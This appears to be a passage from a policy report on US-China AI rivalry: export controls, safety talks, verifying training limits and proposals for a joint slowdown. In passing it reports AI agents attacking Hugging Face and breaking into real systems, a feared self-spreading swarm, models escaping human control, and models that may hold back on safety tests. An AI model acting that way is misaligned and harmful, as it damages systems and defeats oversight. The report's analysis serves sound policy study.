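Washington is also considering limits on the use of Chinese models in the United States. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record. They warned that American companies were adopting the models because they were cheap and easy to customise, and that removing them later would take years. Beijing had been discussing limits on foreign access to its best models since July, so, as the Trivium China Podcast observed, both governments were considering limits on American access to the same models.

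Keeping an untested foreign model out of a power grid is reasonable. But a ban based on nationality would not stop criminals from downloading and using the weights, and it would give Chinese developers less reason to meet American safety standards. A rule that let federal contractors use any model that passed tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would give both American and Chinese developers a reason to make their models safer.

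### How much the controls slow Chinese developers

The most direct estimates of the delay come from people familiar with two Chinese companies. Moonshot rents much of its computing power overseas and expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses that access entirely, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* that Moonshot's Kimi K4 may not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, but the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

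Suppose a developer is four months behind the American frontier on the day it releases a model, then falls another month behind every month until its next release. Its average lag is seven months (4 + 6/2) if it releases a model every six months, and ten months if it releases one every 12. Doubling the interval therefore adds about three months to the average lag, or more if a shortage of chips also makes each new model weaker.

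These forecasts are uncertain. Companies may find it convenient to blame Washington for a late product, and GLM-5.5 was already behind schedule before the November rule could have had much effect. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes GLM-5.5's delay partly to the new defences against distillation. Some data centres may also get licences.

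Chinese factories can't yet make enough AI chips to replace those blocked by the controls. Chris McGuire, who supports the controls, estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's AI chips would supply only about 4 percent as much computing power in 2026 as Nvidia's. If he is roughly right, the controls keep Chinese developers considerably short of computing power, although their models have stayed within months of the frontier.

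### Does a longer lead leave time for safety?

Supporters of controls argue that an American developer with a comfortable lead has time to test its models properly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, the winner's level of safety rises with its lead. The argument holds only if controls lengthen the lead, American companies spend the extra time on safety, and Chinese companies don't become more reckless as they fall behind.

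There is good evidence that controls lengthen the lead. Three extra months would cover a delay like Anthropic's two-month postponement of pretraining.

It is much less certain that companies will use the time this way. Anthropic and Google can overtake OpenAI just as easily with controls on China as without them. The American government could require all of them to use the time for testing, but Trump has rejected calls to slow down. Without such a rule, American companies may keep racing each other even with a larger lead over China.

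Controls can also make Chinese development riskier. A company that is short of chips may cut its safety testing to save computing power. Scarcity also makes open-weight releases more attractive, as Kyle Chan of Brookings has argued, and developers cannot recall a model once its weights are public. Controls therefore help safety most if the US government also tells American companies how to use their lead, because otherwise they have no obligation to use it for safety.

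### Controls as leverage

Another argument for controls is that the United States could relax them in return for Chinese limits on dangerous AI. For this to work, China must want the chips enough to accept those limits, the United States must be willing to sell them, and both must be able to tell whether China is complying.

China and the United States have both already eased export controls in exchange for something else. In the 2025 truce, China suspended its new rare earth rules and the United States suspended its ownership rule. The United States also allowed sales of H20 and H200 chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. Chips suit a gradual deal fairly well because the seller can deliver them in batches and stop if the buyer breaks its promise, though it can't take back those already delivered.

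But the weak demand for H200s suggests that China would offer little in return for chips of that generation. It would probably offer more for Nvidia's newest chips or ASML's best chipmaking machines, which the US government is least willing to let companies sell. Chipmaking machines are also a poor reward for good behaviour, because the buyer can keep using them for years after an agreement collapses.

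China has leverage too. Triolo argues in DigiChina's forum that each new control invites retaliation and that escalation has given neither side a stable advantage. China's threat to magnet supplies helped bring about the 2025 truce, so if an American official offered chips in exchange for safety concessions, China might offer rare earths instead. Sheehan's objection that a grudging concession won't produce sustained safety work applies here too.

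Export controls give the United States real leverage over China, but that leverage is hard to use. It might help secure a narrow promise that the United States could check, such as a limit on very large training runs, but it is a poor way to secure careful testing.

### When safety sounds like containment

Critics argue that export controls lead Chinese officials to see American warnings about AI as excuses for holding China back. This would damage coordination only if officials linked the warnings to the controls and rejected safety measures for that reason.

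Chinese officials raised US export controls at the 2024 talks in Geneva and, according to Lee, initially suspected that Mythos was a pretext. Fudan University describes the Trump administration's licensing as "aggressive and transactional" and warns that a country's ability to train frontier models may come to depend on White House approval.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the remote-access rule and directed BIS to issue it. The Treasury also leads the AI talks with China, and BIS filed the rule three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. A Chinese negotiator could fairly conclude that the officials offering to discuss shared dangers were also trying to limit China's computing power.

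However, there is less evidence that this suspicion makes China reject safety measures. Twelve days after the American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying models, Chinese officials held AI talks in New York and agreed to the incident channel that same week. MiniMax and DeepSeek tightened their release policies in the autumn, as the threat of new controls grew. Both companies were responding mainly to their own tests and to Chinese evaluators, whose warnings don't sound like attempts to contain China.

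Export controls probably make requests for a slowdown harder than any other kind of coordination. An American who supports both a pause and chip restrictions is asking China to stop while the United States is ahead, and is also supporting a policy that makes it harder for China to catch up. The request can therefore look like an attempt to preserve the American lead. That suspicion is less of an obstacle to an incident alert or a published test, which Chinese experts can check and use for their own purposes.

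Lifting the controls might not restore trust. Chinese officials might see it as proof that American safety concerns were never sincere, or that pressure had worked. China has now cited misuse and human control to justify its own restrictions, so its officials can hardly claim that every such argument is a pretext.

### Self-sufficiency and the loss of a future check

The final argument is that export controls could give the United States a few years' lead but make a later agreement to limit AI training harder to verify. Such an agreement would be easier to check if both countries used chips from a few known suppliers, which could keep sales records or build in ways to check how customers use the chips. The United States may lose that option if controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei and China succeeds in building its own chips.

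Huawei's 2023 phone and the weak demand for H200s support this argument. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a protected market, because developers that might have preferred Nvidia had to buy from domestic suppliers.

But the argument holds only if China would have remained dependent on foreign chips without the controls. Beijing was already spending heavily on its own chip industry by 2014 and released its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. The controls probably sped up a policy that would have continued anyway. Chinese regulators also summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over fears that its H20 chip could contain a backdoor. A government with those fears might refuse American chips that report their location, even if it had no supply of its own.

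Verification would still be possible if China made its own advanced chips. The factories that make them are large, expensive and few, so inspectors could in principle count the chips leaving them. The inspectors would need China's permission, whereas the US government can now learn a good deal from Nvidia and TSMC without it.

This potential loss is a reason to work on inspection methods while China still needs foreign technology. It is a weaker reason to drop the controls. Beijing has already turned down most of the American chips it could buy and discourages companies from ordering them, so the United States can't keep China dependent by offering them.

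### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

Stanciuc reports that before the September 2026 summit in Washington, US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks in New York excluded controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools, the issue Beijing had pressed most consistently to reopen. Critics could say that this left the talks with little substance, because China had to discuss American concerns while the United States refused to discuss China's main one.

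Keeping export controls off the agenda does more good than harm for the subjects the two governments have chosen so far. Officials can define a serious incident, compare testing methods or name a duty officer without deciding who may buy an Nvidia H200 chip. If chips were on the agenda, each of these small steps could be delayed until the governments agreed on a bargain that neither is ready to make. American officials would also face accusations in Congress of giving up the country's lead in exchange for a point of contact.

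Even joint safety research would need little of the restricted hardware. Many tests of a finished model would fit on fewer than 760 H200s, so a Chinese team could run them in a foreign data centre with no other large Chinese customers. BIS is taking comments on the remote-access rule until 19 January 2027 and could add a clear exemption for such work.

Chips are excluded from the agenda, but negotiators still think about them, especially since the November rule. Washington could reduce the damage without weakening any control if it gave Beijing notice of new rules through a separate channel and did not issue them in the same week as a summit.

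Negotiators can discuss warnings and tests without discussing chips, but an agreement to slow AI development would have to limit training. The United States and China would then have to discuss how much computing power each may use, and China would be unlikely to accept an equal slowdown while American export controls kept its supply far smaller.

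## Mistrust, verification and proposals for a joint slowdown

Mistrust, like unequal chip supplies, is an obstacle to a joint slowdown. Each government expects the other to break its promises or use a safety agreement against it. Inspections could settle some of these doubts, but with current methods, inspectors can check promises about published models and large data centres much better than promises about research.

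### What Washington suspects

American sceptics often cite a September 2015 agreement in which Presidents Obama and Xi promised that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets that would give its own companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, so it still allowed China to steal the plans of an American fighter jet for its air force, but not to pass a stolen chemical formula to a Chinese manufacturer.

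Chinese hacking fell for a while, though perhaps not because of the agreement. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it linked to China and counted fewer than 10 active break-ins a month by spring 2016, down from more than 60 in early 2013. The decline began in mid-2014, soon after American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces may also have contributed, and some of the decline may reflect hackers getting better at avoiding detection.

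In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later, prosecutors charged two men with hacking companies in at least a dozen countries in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations. China may have kept its promise for about two years and dropped it as the trade war began, or it may have moved the hacking from the army to civilian spies who hid it better.

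Outsiders can't easily tell whether the agreement was breached, because a breach depended on the purpose of the theft. An investigator had to show both who took a file and whom the thief meant to benefit. An AI agreement that banned models "for offensive purposes" would be hard to verify for the same reason.

Ties between Chinese developers and the armed forces are the other main reason for suspicion. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its trade blacklist for helping to modernise the Chinese military, and the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of military-linked companies. Both companies rejected the claims. A 2017 Chinese law also requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, so American officials doubt that a developer could refuse to help.

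The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, raised military concerns about Chinese AI in a 2026 report, which the Chinese site Huxiu published in translation. CNAS judges that leading Chinese models can already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, though their energy use and slow responses have prevented wide deployment. It wants the US Commerce Department to publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release.

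American developers have military ties too. In Leicht and Singer (2026), *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Singer calls American AI companies "central collaborators" in promoting national security, so a Chinese planner has the same reason to worry. These ties mean that secretly breaking an agreement could bring a military advantage, but they don't show that a company would lie about a safety test.

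### What Beijing suspects

In its preface to the CNAS report, Huxiu says the report's list of threats serves to lobby the American government for an old policy of suppressing China. Such readings are easy to support because Americans who fear AI often recommend the same measures as those who fear China. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can govern AI by controlling access to computing power. This idea appeals to safety researchers because chips are easier to count than algorithms, and to American strategists because China is short of chips.

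Some American developers also say openly that they want to keep China behind. An Anthropic policy paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, democracies have a commanding lead because they tightened chip controls and disrupted distillation. In the bad one, China is competitive near the frontier. A Chinese official who has read this will naturally wonder about the company's motives when it asks the world to slow down.

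China's state broadcaster has asked for evidence that American rules apply to American companies. Ahead of the September talks, it argued that Washington should investigate Anthropic and make it submit to outside audits before asking China to restrict models or disclose risks. The Center for American Progress replies that the United States already does much of this. State prosecutors are investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law requires independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. Washington had also briefly removed Anthropic's models from the market, but not Chinese open-weight models. But the rules behind such decisions are secret, so Beijing cannot confirm that they are strict.

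### Amodei's essay and the replies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which could feed both suspicions. Amodei (2026) argues that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer because it now helps build its successors. He also cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

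He wants developers to slow down without halting training. An extra year or two before models reach critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, he thinks, because today's models are finally capable enough to study. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts get the access of an employee, check safety promises and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
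2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The essay also says that America's ability to slow down depends on its lead over China. To protect that lead, Amodei asked the US government to stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling, remote access and distillation.

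Beijing responded within two days. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence that Washington wants "technological hegemony in AI". In the same report, technology commentator Xiang Ligang says Amodei accepts that China's cooperation is needed while openly seeking to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-weight models.

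Xin Qiang of Fudan University objected more broadly in Chen (2026), *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, that AI governance should not lock in existing advantages and that the American preoccupation with China pushes safety aside. Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who thinks the companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running".

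All of these remarks appeared in state media, which were unlikely to print praise. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, covers a wider range of reactions and finds scepticism rather than rejection. Much of the coverage in Chinese technology and business media was factual. Some sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that the plan could work. Some influential members of China's AI policy community said privately that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one response.

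Sheehan and Zhuang also point out that the Chinese government did not respond to earlier calls for a slowdown. In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had said that safety might require a deliberate slowdown, and Chinese media reported some of this. The government attacked the idea only when Amodei combined it with chip controls and criticism of the Communist Party, and its replies mostly addressed those additions. His essay was also far more prominent than the earlier statements, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the government seems to have objected more to Amodei and his other demands than to the idea of slowing down.

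Some Americans share the Chinese doubts about motive. David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, notes in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) makes the opposite complaint. It will be hard to reach an agreement on a plan that Beijing sees as containment and some in Washington see as surrender.

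In November, Amodei (2026) again argued for both coordination with China and firm export controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a law with speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. He described stopping or pausing AI altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable".

### How good does a check have to be?

Verification can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose two countries agree to slow down, and each gets 4 if both comply and 2 if both race. A country that cheats in secret gets 5, but if the other notices in time, both go back to racing and each gets 2. If u is the chance that the cheating goes unnoticed, a country that cheats gets an average of 5u + 2(1 − u), or 2 + 3u. This is less than 4 whenever u is below two-thirds, so a check that catches one violation in three is just enough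 to remove the incentive to cheat.

If secret cheating is worth 20, perhaps because it would bring military dominance, the average value of cheating is 2 + 18u. The check must then catch at least eight of every nine attempts. People who believe that the winner takes all therefore need much better inspections than people who expect a rival to catch up again. Much of the disagreement about whether an AI treaty is verifiable comes from different estimates of how much secret cheating is worth.

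### Testing the other side's models

Foreign institutes can already test Chinese open-weight models without China's permission. CAISI, the American testing centre, has published several such evaluations, and Britain's AISI has added its own.

| Model | Tester | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 and V3.1, 2025 | CAISI | Behind American models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, against 8 percent for American models |
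| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | CAISI | The best Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Helped develop attacks, but seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Far behind on writing attack code |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI | Comparable to Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on simulated network attacks |

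CAISI estimates models' overall ability with a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and uses all the answers to estimate how able each model is and how hard each task is. Every 400 points on its scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91 percent. CAISI calculates the lag in months by comparing when American and Chinese models reach the same level.

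The figure for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives its overall score as 32.2 percent, against an average of 76.2 percent for the top American models. But CAISI warns of a wide margin of error, because the estimate comes from a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target program in those tasks, but a model with a 7 percent chance of success on each task would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing all 41, so the result doesn't rule out the ability.

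Tests can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. The testers may have prompted the model poorly, the model may have held back, or someone may later train the missing skill into it.

Testing a published model can measure how dangerous it is, but cannot confirm that its developer made it less dangerous. Moonshot said it had deliberately reduced the ability of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, to write attack code. In December, after the weights came out, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that it matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot may still have told the truth, but outsiders cannot check because only the company has the original version for comparison.

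China can't check American private models as easily, and it has some reason to doubt CAISI's conclusions, because the Commerce Department runs CAISI and also enforces the chip controls. China could respond by running CAISI's tests on the same Chinese weights and publishing the results.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

A limit on large training runs would be easier to check than a limit on what AI models can do, because large runs need thousands of chips at one site or several closely linked sites. Inspectors would have to know how many chips a country has and where they are.

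Counts of the advanced AI chips in China are already unreliable. In 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand of them into the country in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Foreign governments know even less about how many chips Huawei makes. An agreement would therefore need declarations from both countries, which inspectors could compare with factory output and sales records.

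Large data centres are harder to hide. An Nvidia H200 chip uses up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that with the rest of its server and the cooling. A site with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellite images can show the cooling equipment and power lines.

Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ operations. At 40 percent of peak speed, 100,000 H200 chips would reach the limit in 29 days. A site with 10,000 chips would need nearly ten months, but it would use only about 14 megawatts and look like any other data centre. A country that rushed would therefore probably be caught, but it might avoid detection by training more slowly on fewer chips. Violations of a stricter limit would be much harder to detect, because a model like DeepSeek's V3 needs only several hundred such chips for a few months.

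Satellites and power meters can't show what the chips are computing. A data centre that serves millions of customers during the day could train a forbidden model at night. To rule this out, inspectors would need evidence from the chips or from people inside the building.

### Checks inside the chip

The simplest hardware check verifies a chip's location. A server at a known place sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer. Members of the US Congress proposed compulsory location checks for exported chips in 2025. Such checks could expose smuggling, but they provide no information about training.

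The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious verification method in 2023. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was working on, and the developer would keep a log of its training runs. Inspectors would check the records from a random sample of chips against the log. They could also repeat short stretches of the training to catch a false log.

With random sampling, inspectors need to check relatively few chips. If a developer uses 1 percent of its chips for a hidden run, each randomly chosen chip has a 99 percent chance of not being part of it. The chance of missing the run after checking 300 chips is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent, however many chips the developer owns. But the sample includes only chips that inspectors know about. The method also needs chips that owners cannot tamper with, and China already suspects American chips of containing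 backdoors. No country uses such a system for arms control today, and Singer describes the science of verification as "nascent".

### Inspectors on site

American and Soviet inspectors monitored each other's missile factories for 13 years under a 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. They stayed at the gates in Votkinsk and in Magna, Utah, and checked vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, without having to see how the factories made their other missiles. Inspectors could count chips leaving a factory in much the same way.

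Amodei's embedded evaluators would see far more, because they would have access to models, logs and internal messages. They could learn whether a developer had really delayed a training run or was using an unreleased model in a way it had promised not to. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord has recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

Karpf objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have influence because the state can punish a bank that ignores them. Evaluators whom a company invites can only report what they find, and perhaps only if the company allows it. A law could fix this within one country, but it wouldn't persuade Moonshot to give American evaluators free access to its offices, or Anthropic to admit Chinese ones, since either team could steal what it was inspecting. More realistically, each country would use its own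 evaluators and let the other country question them. Much would then depend on whether evaluators in either country could safely report bad news about a favoured company.

The methods therefore suit different promises:

| Promise | Best available check | How reliable it is |
|---|---|---|
| This published model lacks a dangerous skill | Foreign tests of the weights | Good at finding the skill, poor at proving its absence |
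| We test models before publishing them | Test records, compared with foreign results | Fair, but a failure comes to light only after release |
| We will not exceed a very high training limit | Chip counts, satellites and power use | Fairly good for fast runs on declared sites |
| We will not exceed a low training limit | Records inside the chips | Unproven, and useless for hidden chips |
| We have paused training for three months | Embedded evaluators | Good at one company, if it cannot hide a second site |
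| We don't use secret models for certain work | Embedded evaluators with access to logs | Moderate, and unavailable between rivals today |
| We have stopped research on better algorithms | None | Very poor |

A limit on algorithmic research is the hardest to check because a good idea can be written down in a few pages and tested on a few chips. Unchecked algorithmic progress also weakens every limit on computing power, since better algorithms let a developer build a stronger model without exceeding the limit. Secret research could become harder to detect if AI systems do more of the work. The absence of hundreds of scientists from conferences might reveal a secret project, but a secret model and a moderate number of chips could replace those scientists.

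### Is it true that America can't slow down unless China does?

Derek Thompson often hears an argument with three premises and a conclusion, which Thompson put to a dozen experts:

1. America has to slow down, or it may build a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't.
4. So America can't.

According to the Center for American Progress, Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

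The rest of the argument for a joint slowdown matters only to people who accept that AI development needs to slow down. In September, Chen reports, Trump called AI's critics "very negative forces" who bring up scenarios that will not happen. That is hard to accept after the year's accidents, in which models from several companies broke into real systems. But the accidents don't show how much a delay would help. Extra time would reduce the danger only if developers used it to find out why their models misbehave.

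Whether China would also need to slow down depends on how much America slows down and for how long. If American developers worked at half speed for six months while China continued at full speed, America would lose three months of its lead. It would still be ahead if the lead is between four and nine months, as most measurements suggest. The claim that China must slow down too is much more plausible for an indefinite halt.

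America would lose less of its lead if Chinese progress depends partly on American models. *America First*, a newsletter post, suggests that a slowdown among American developers alone might preserve their lead, because companies abroad learn from the abilities that American models display. If half of China's progress came from this learning, the same six-month slowdown would shorten America's lead by one and a half months rather than three. The post calls this idea speculative and proposes that researchers measure the dependence. It also notes that companies could publish new abilities more slowly without slowing their internal work nearly as much. That might protect the lead, but it would do little about a model that escapes before its release.

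It is also unclear how much losing the lead would matter. Bessent fears permanent subservience if China reaches superintelligence first. Sheehan told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real, but that nuclear security experts find it hard to believe in such a decisive advantage. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that America can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never explains how a small lead in models becomes military domination.

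For now, the public evidence supports the premise that China refuses to slow down. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "Development is paramount". Chinese companies are also becoming more ambitious. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that more of them take AGI and self-improving AI seriously than most people believe.

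Despite his refusal, Gao wanted regulation that would make AI systems trustworthy without holding back the technology. Singer thinks Beijing's position reflects the current rivalry and may change if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Center for American Progress argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to care, because a rogue system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The center also suspects Beijing fears American models more than Chinese ones, in which case China might welcome an American slowdown without slowing down itself.

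The autumn's delayed releases and Qiushi's warning about an intelligence explosion suggest that Chinese attitudes are changing, but they don't amount to a slowdown. Neither government has publicly asked the other for a slowdown on stated terms, so the third premise is a reasonable but untested prediction.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow, since they rule out at most a long halt by America alone. They don't rule out a few weeks of extra testing, a delay shorter than the lead, or an attempt to change China's answer. The argument can also be self-fulfilling, because a Chinese official can make the same case about America and cite Bessent's remark as evidence that the other side won't pause.

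### A mutual pause

In a mutual pause, both countries would stop training models beyond some limit until they understood the danger better. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, but its letter addressed AI laboratories rather than the two countries. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California drafted a full treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100-class chips. The researchers set these limits very low to make secret training slow. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 such chips would take about five years to reach the training limit. The treaty would also restrict some AI research, since better algorithms would otherwise undermine it.

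Supporters say nothing weaker would stop a race towards a system that might kill everyone. If they are right about the danger, the intrusiveness is minor by comparison. A simple limit on training also avoids arguments about which abilities are dangerous.

Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he thinks that AI's benefits are too great to delay and that developers can build it safely. American hawks fear that China would cheat, and Chinese critics fear that a pause would freeze the American lead. The two groups can't both be right about who would gain, but either fear is enough to prevent agreement. If Beijing asked for more chips in return for a pause, Washington would see the deal as rewarding China for stopping.

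Before a pause began, the two governments would also need to agree on what safety evidence would let training resume, and on what each could do if the other resumed early. If research on algorithms continued during the pause, developers could return to training with much better methods and make several months' progress in a few weeks.

### Bans on particular systems

A narrower agreement would ban only certain systems. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Tsinghua scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, so the idea has respected supporters inside and outside China. McGuire's mutual constraints and Triolo's red lines could also take this form.

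This approach fits official Chinese statements better than a pause. China's state broadcaster has mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of "capabilities that could genuinely cause serious harm", and Gao also wants rules for risky systems. Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement is close to such a ban. It would leave most AI products alone and target the process that both Qiushi and Anthropic consider dangerous.

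The main weakness of proposals for a joint slowdown is their definitions. A ban on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks would also cover models that companies use to repair their own software. Leicht points out that the industry hasn't agreed on what pacing should measure, such as abilities, computing power or the resources a company devotes to new systems. Self-improvement is even harder to define, because AI already helps write the software for its successors and there is no obvious point at which it begins to do so autonomously.

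Tests could roughly enforce some bans on published models. A private model that helps to train its successor would never reach a foreign tester, so a ban on self-improvement would depend on evaluators inside the company. MacCarthy and Schonander think red lines and release restrictions should wait until regular technical contact has restored some trust. Their caution makes sense for bans that nobody can check, but less sense for a shared rule on testing open-weight models, because foreign institutes can already check those models.

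### "We will if you will"

Conditional promises are meant to remove the risk of going first. One country announces that it will adopt a stated precaution as soon as the other does the same. If both prefer joint restraint to a race, neither has to be careful alone, and the country in the lead can make the offer without slowing down.

Several people have come close to making such a promise. Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too, and Amodei has ruled one out for American companies unless China joins. Anthropic has said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI. The Center for American Progress finds hope even in Bessent's dismissal, because a country that won't pause unless its rival does might reconsider if the rival were willing. In these statements, no one specifies exactly what they would stop, for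 how long, or what evidence from China would be enough.

Without such details, a company that is sure its rivals will refuse can win praise by offering to pause if they pause too. This is more or less what Ma Jihua accuses American companies of doing. A serious offer would specify the precaution, how compliance would be verified, when it would start and what would justify withdrawing. It would also specify which companies must take part, because Leicht warns that the danger remains almost as great if one major developer stays out.

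The nuclear test ban shows how the conditions in an agreement can keep it from taking effect. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, but it cannot come into force until 44 named countries, including both of them, ratify it. Each could wait for the other, and the treaty has never come into force. Even so, the testing halts that each country had declared on its own lasted for decades.

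MacCarthy and Schonander favour acting in parallel and oppose making one side's safeguards depend on the other's. They are right about precautions such as testing before release, which a country needs anyway. Conditional promises make more sense for restraint that requires a real sacrifice, such as a long delay in training, but the checks on that kind of restraint are also the weakest.
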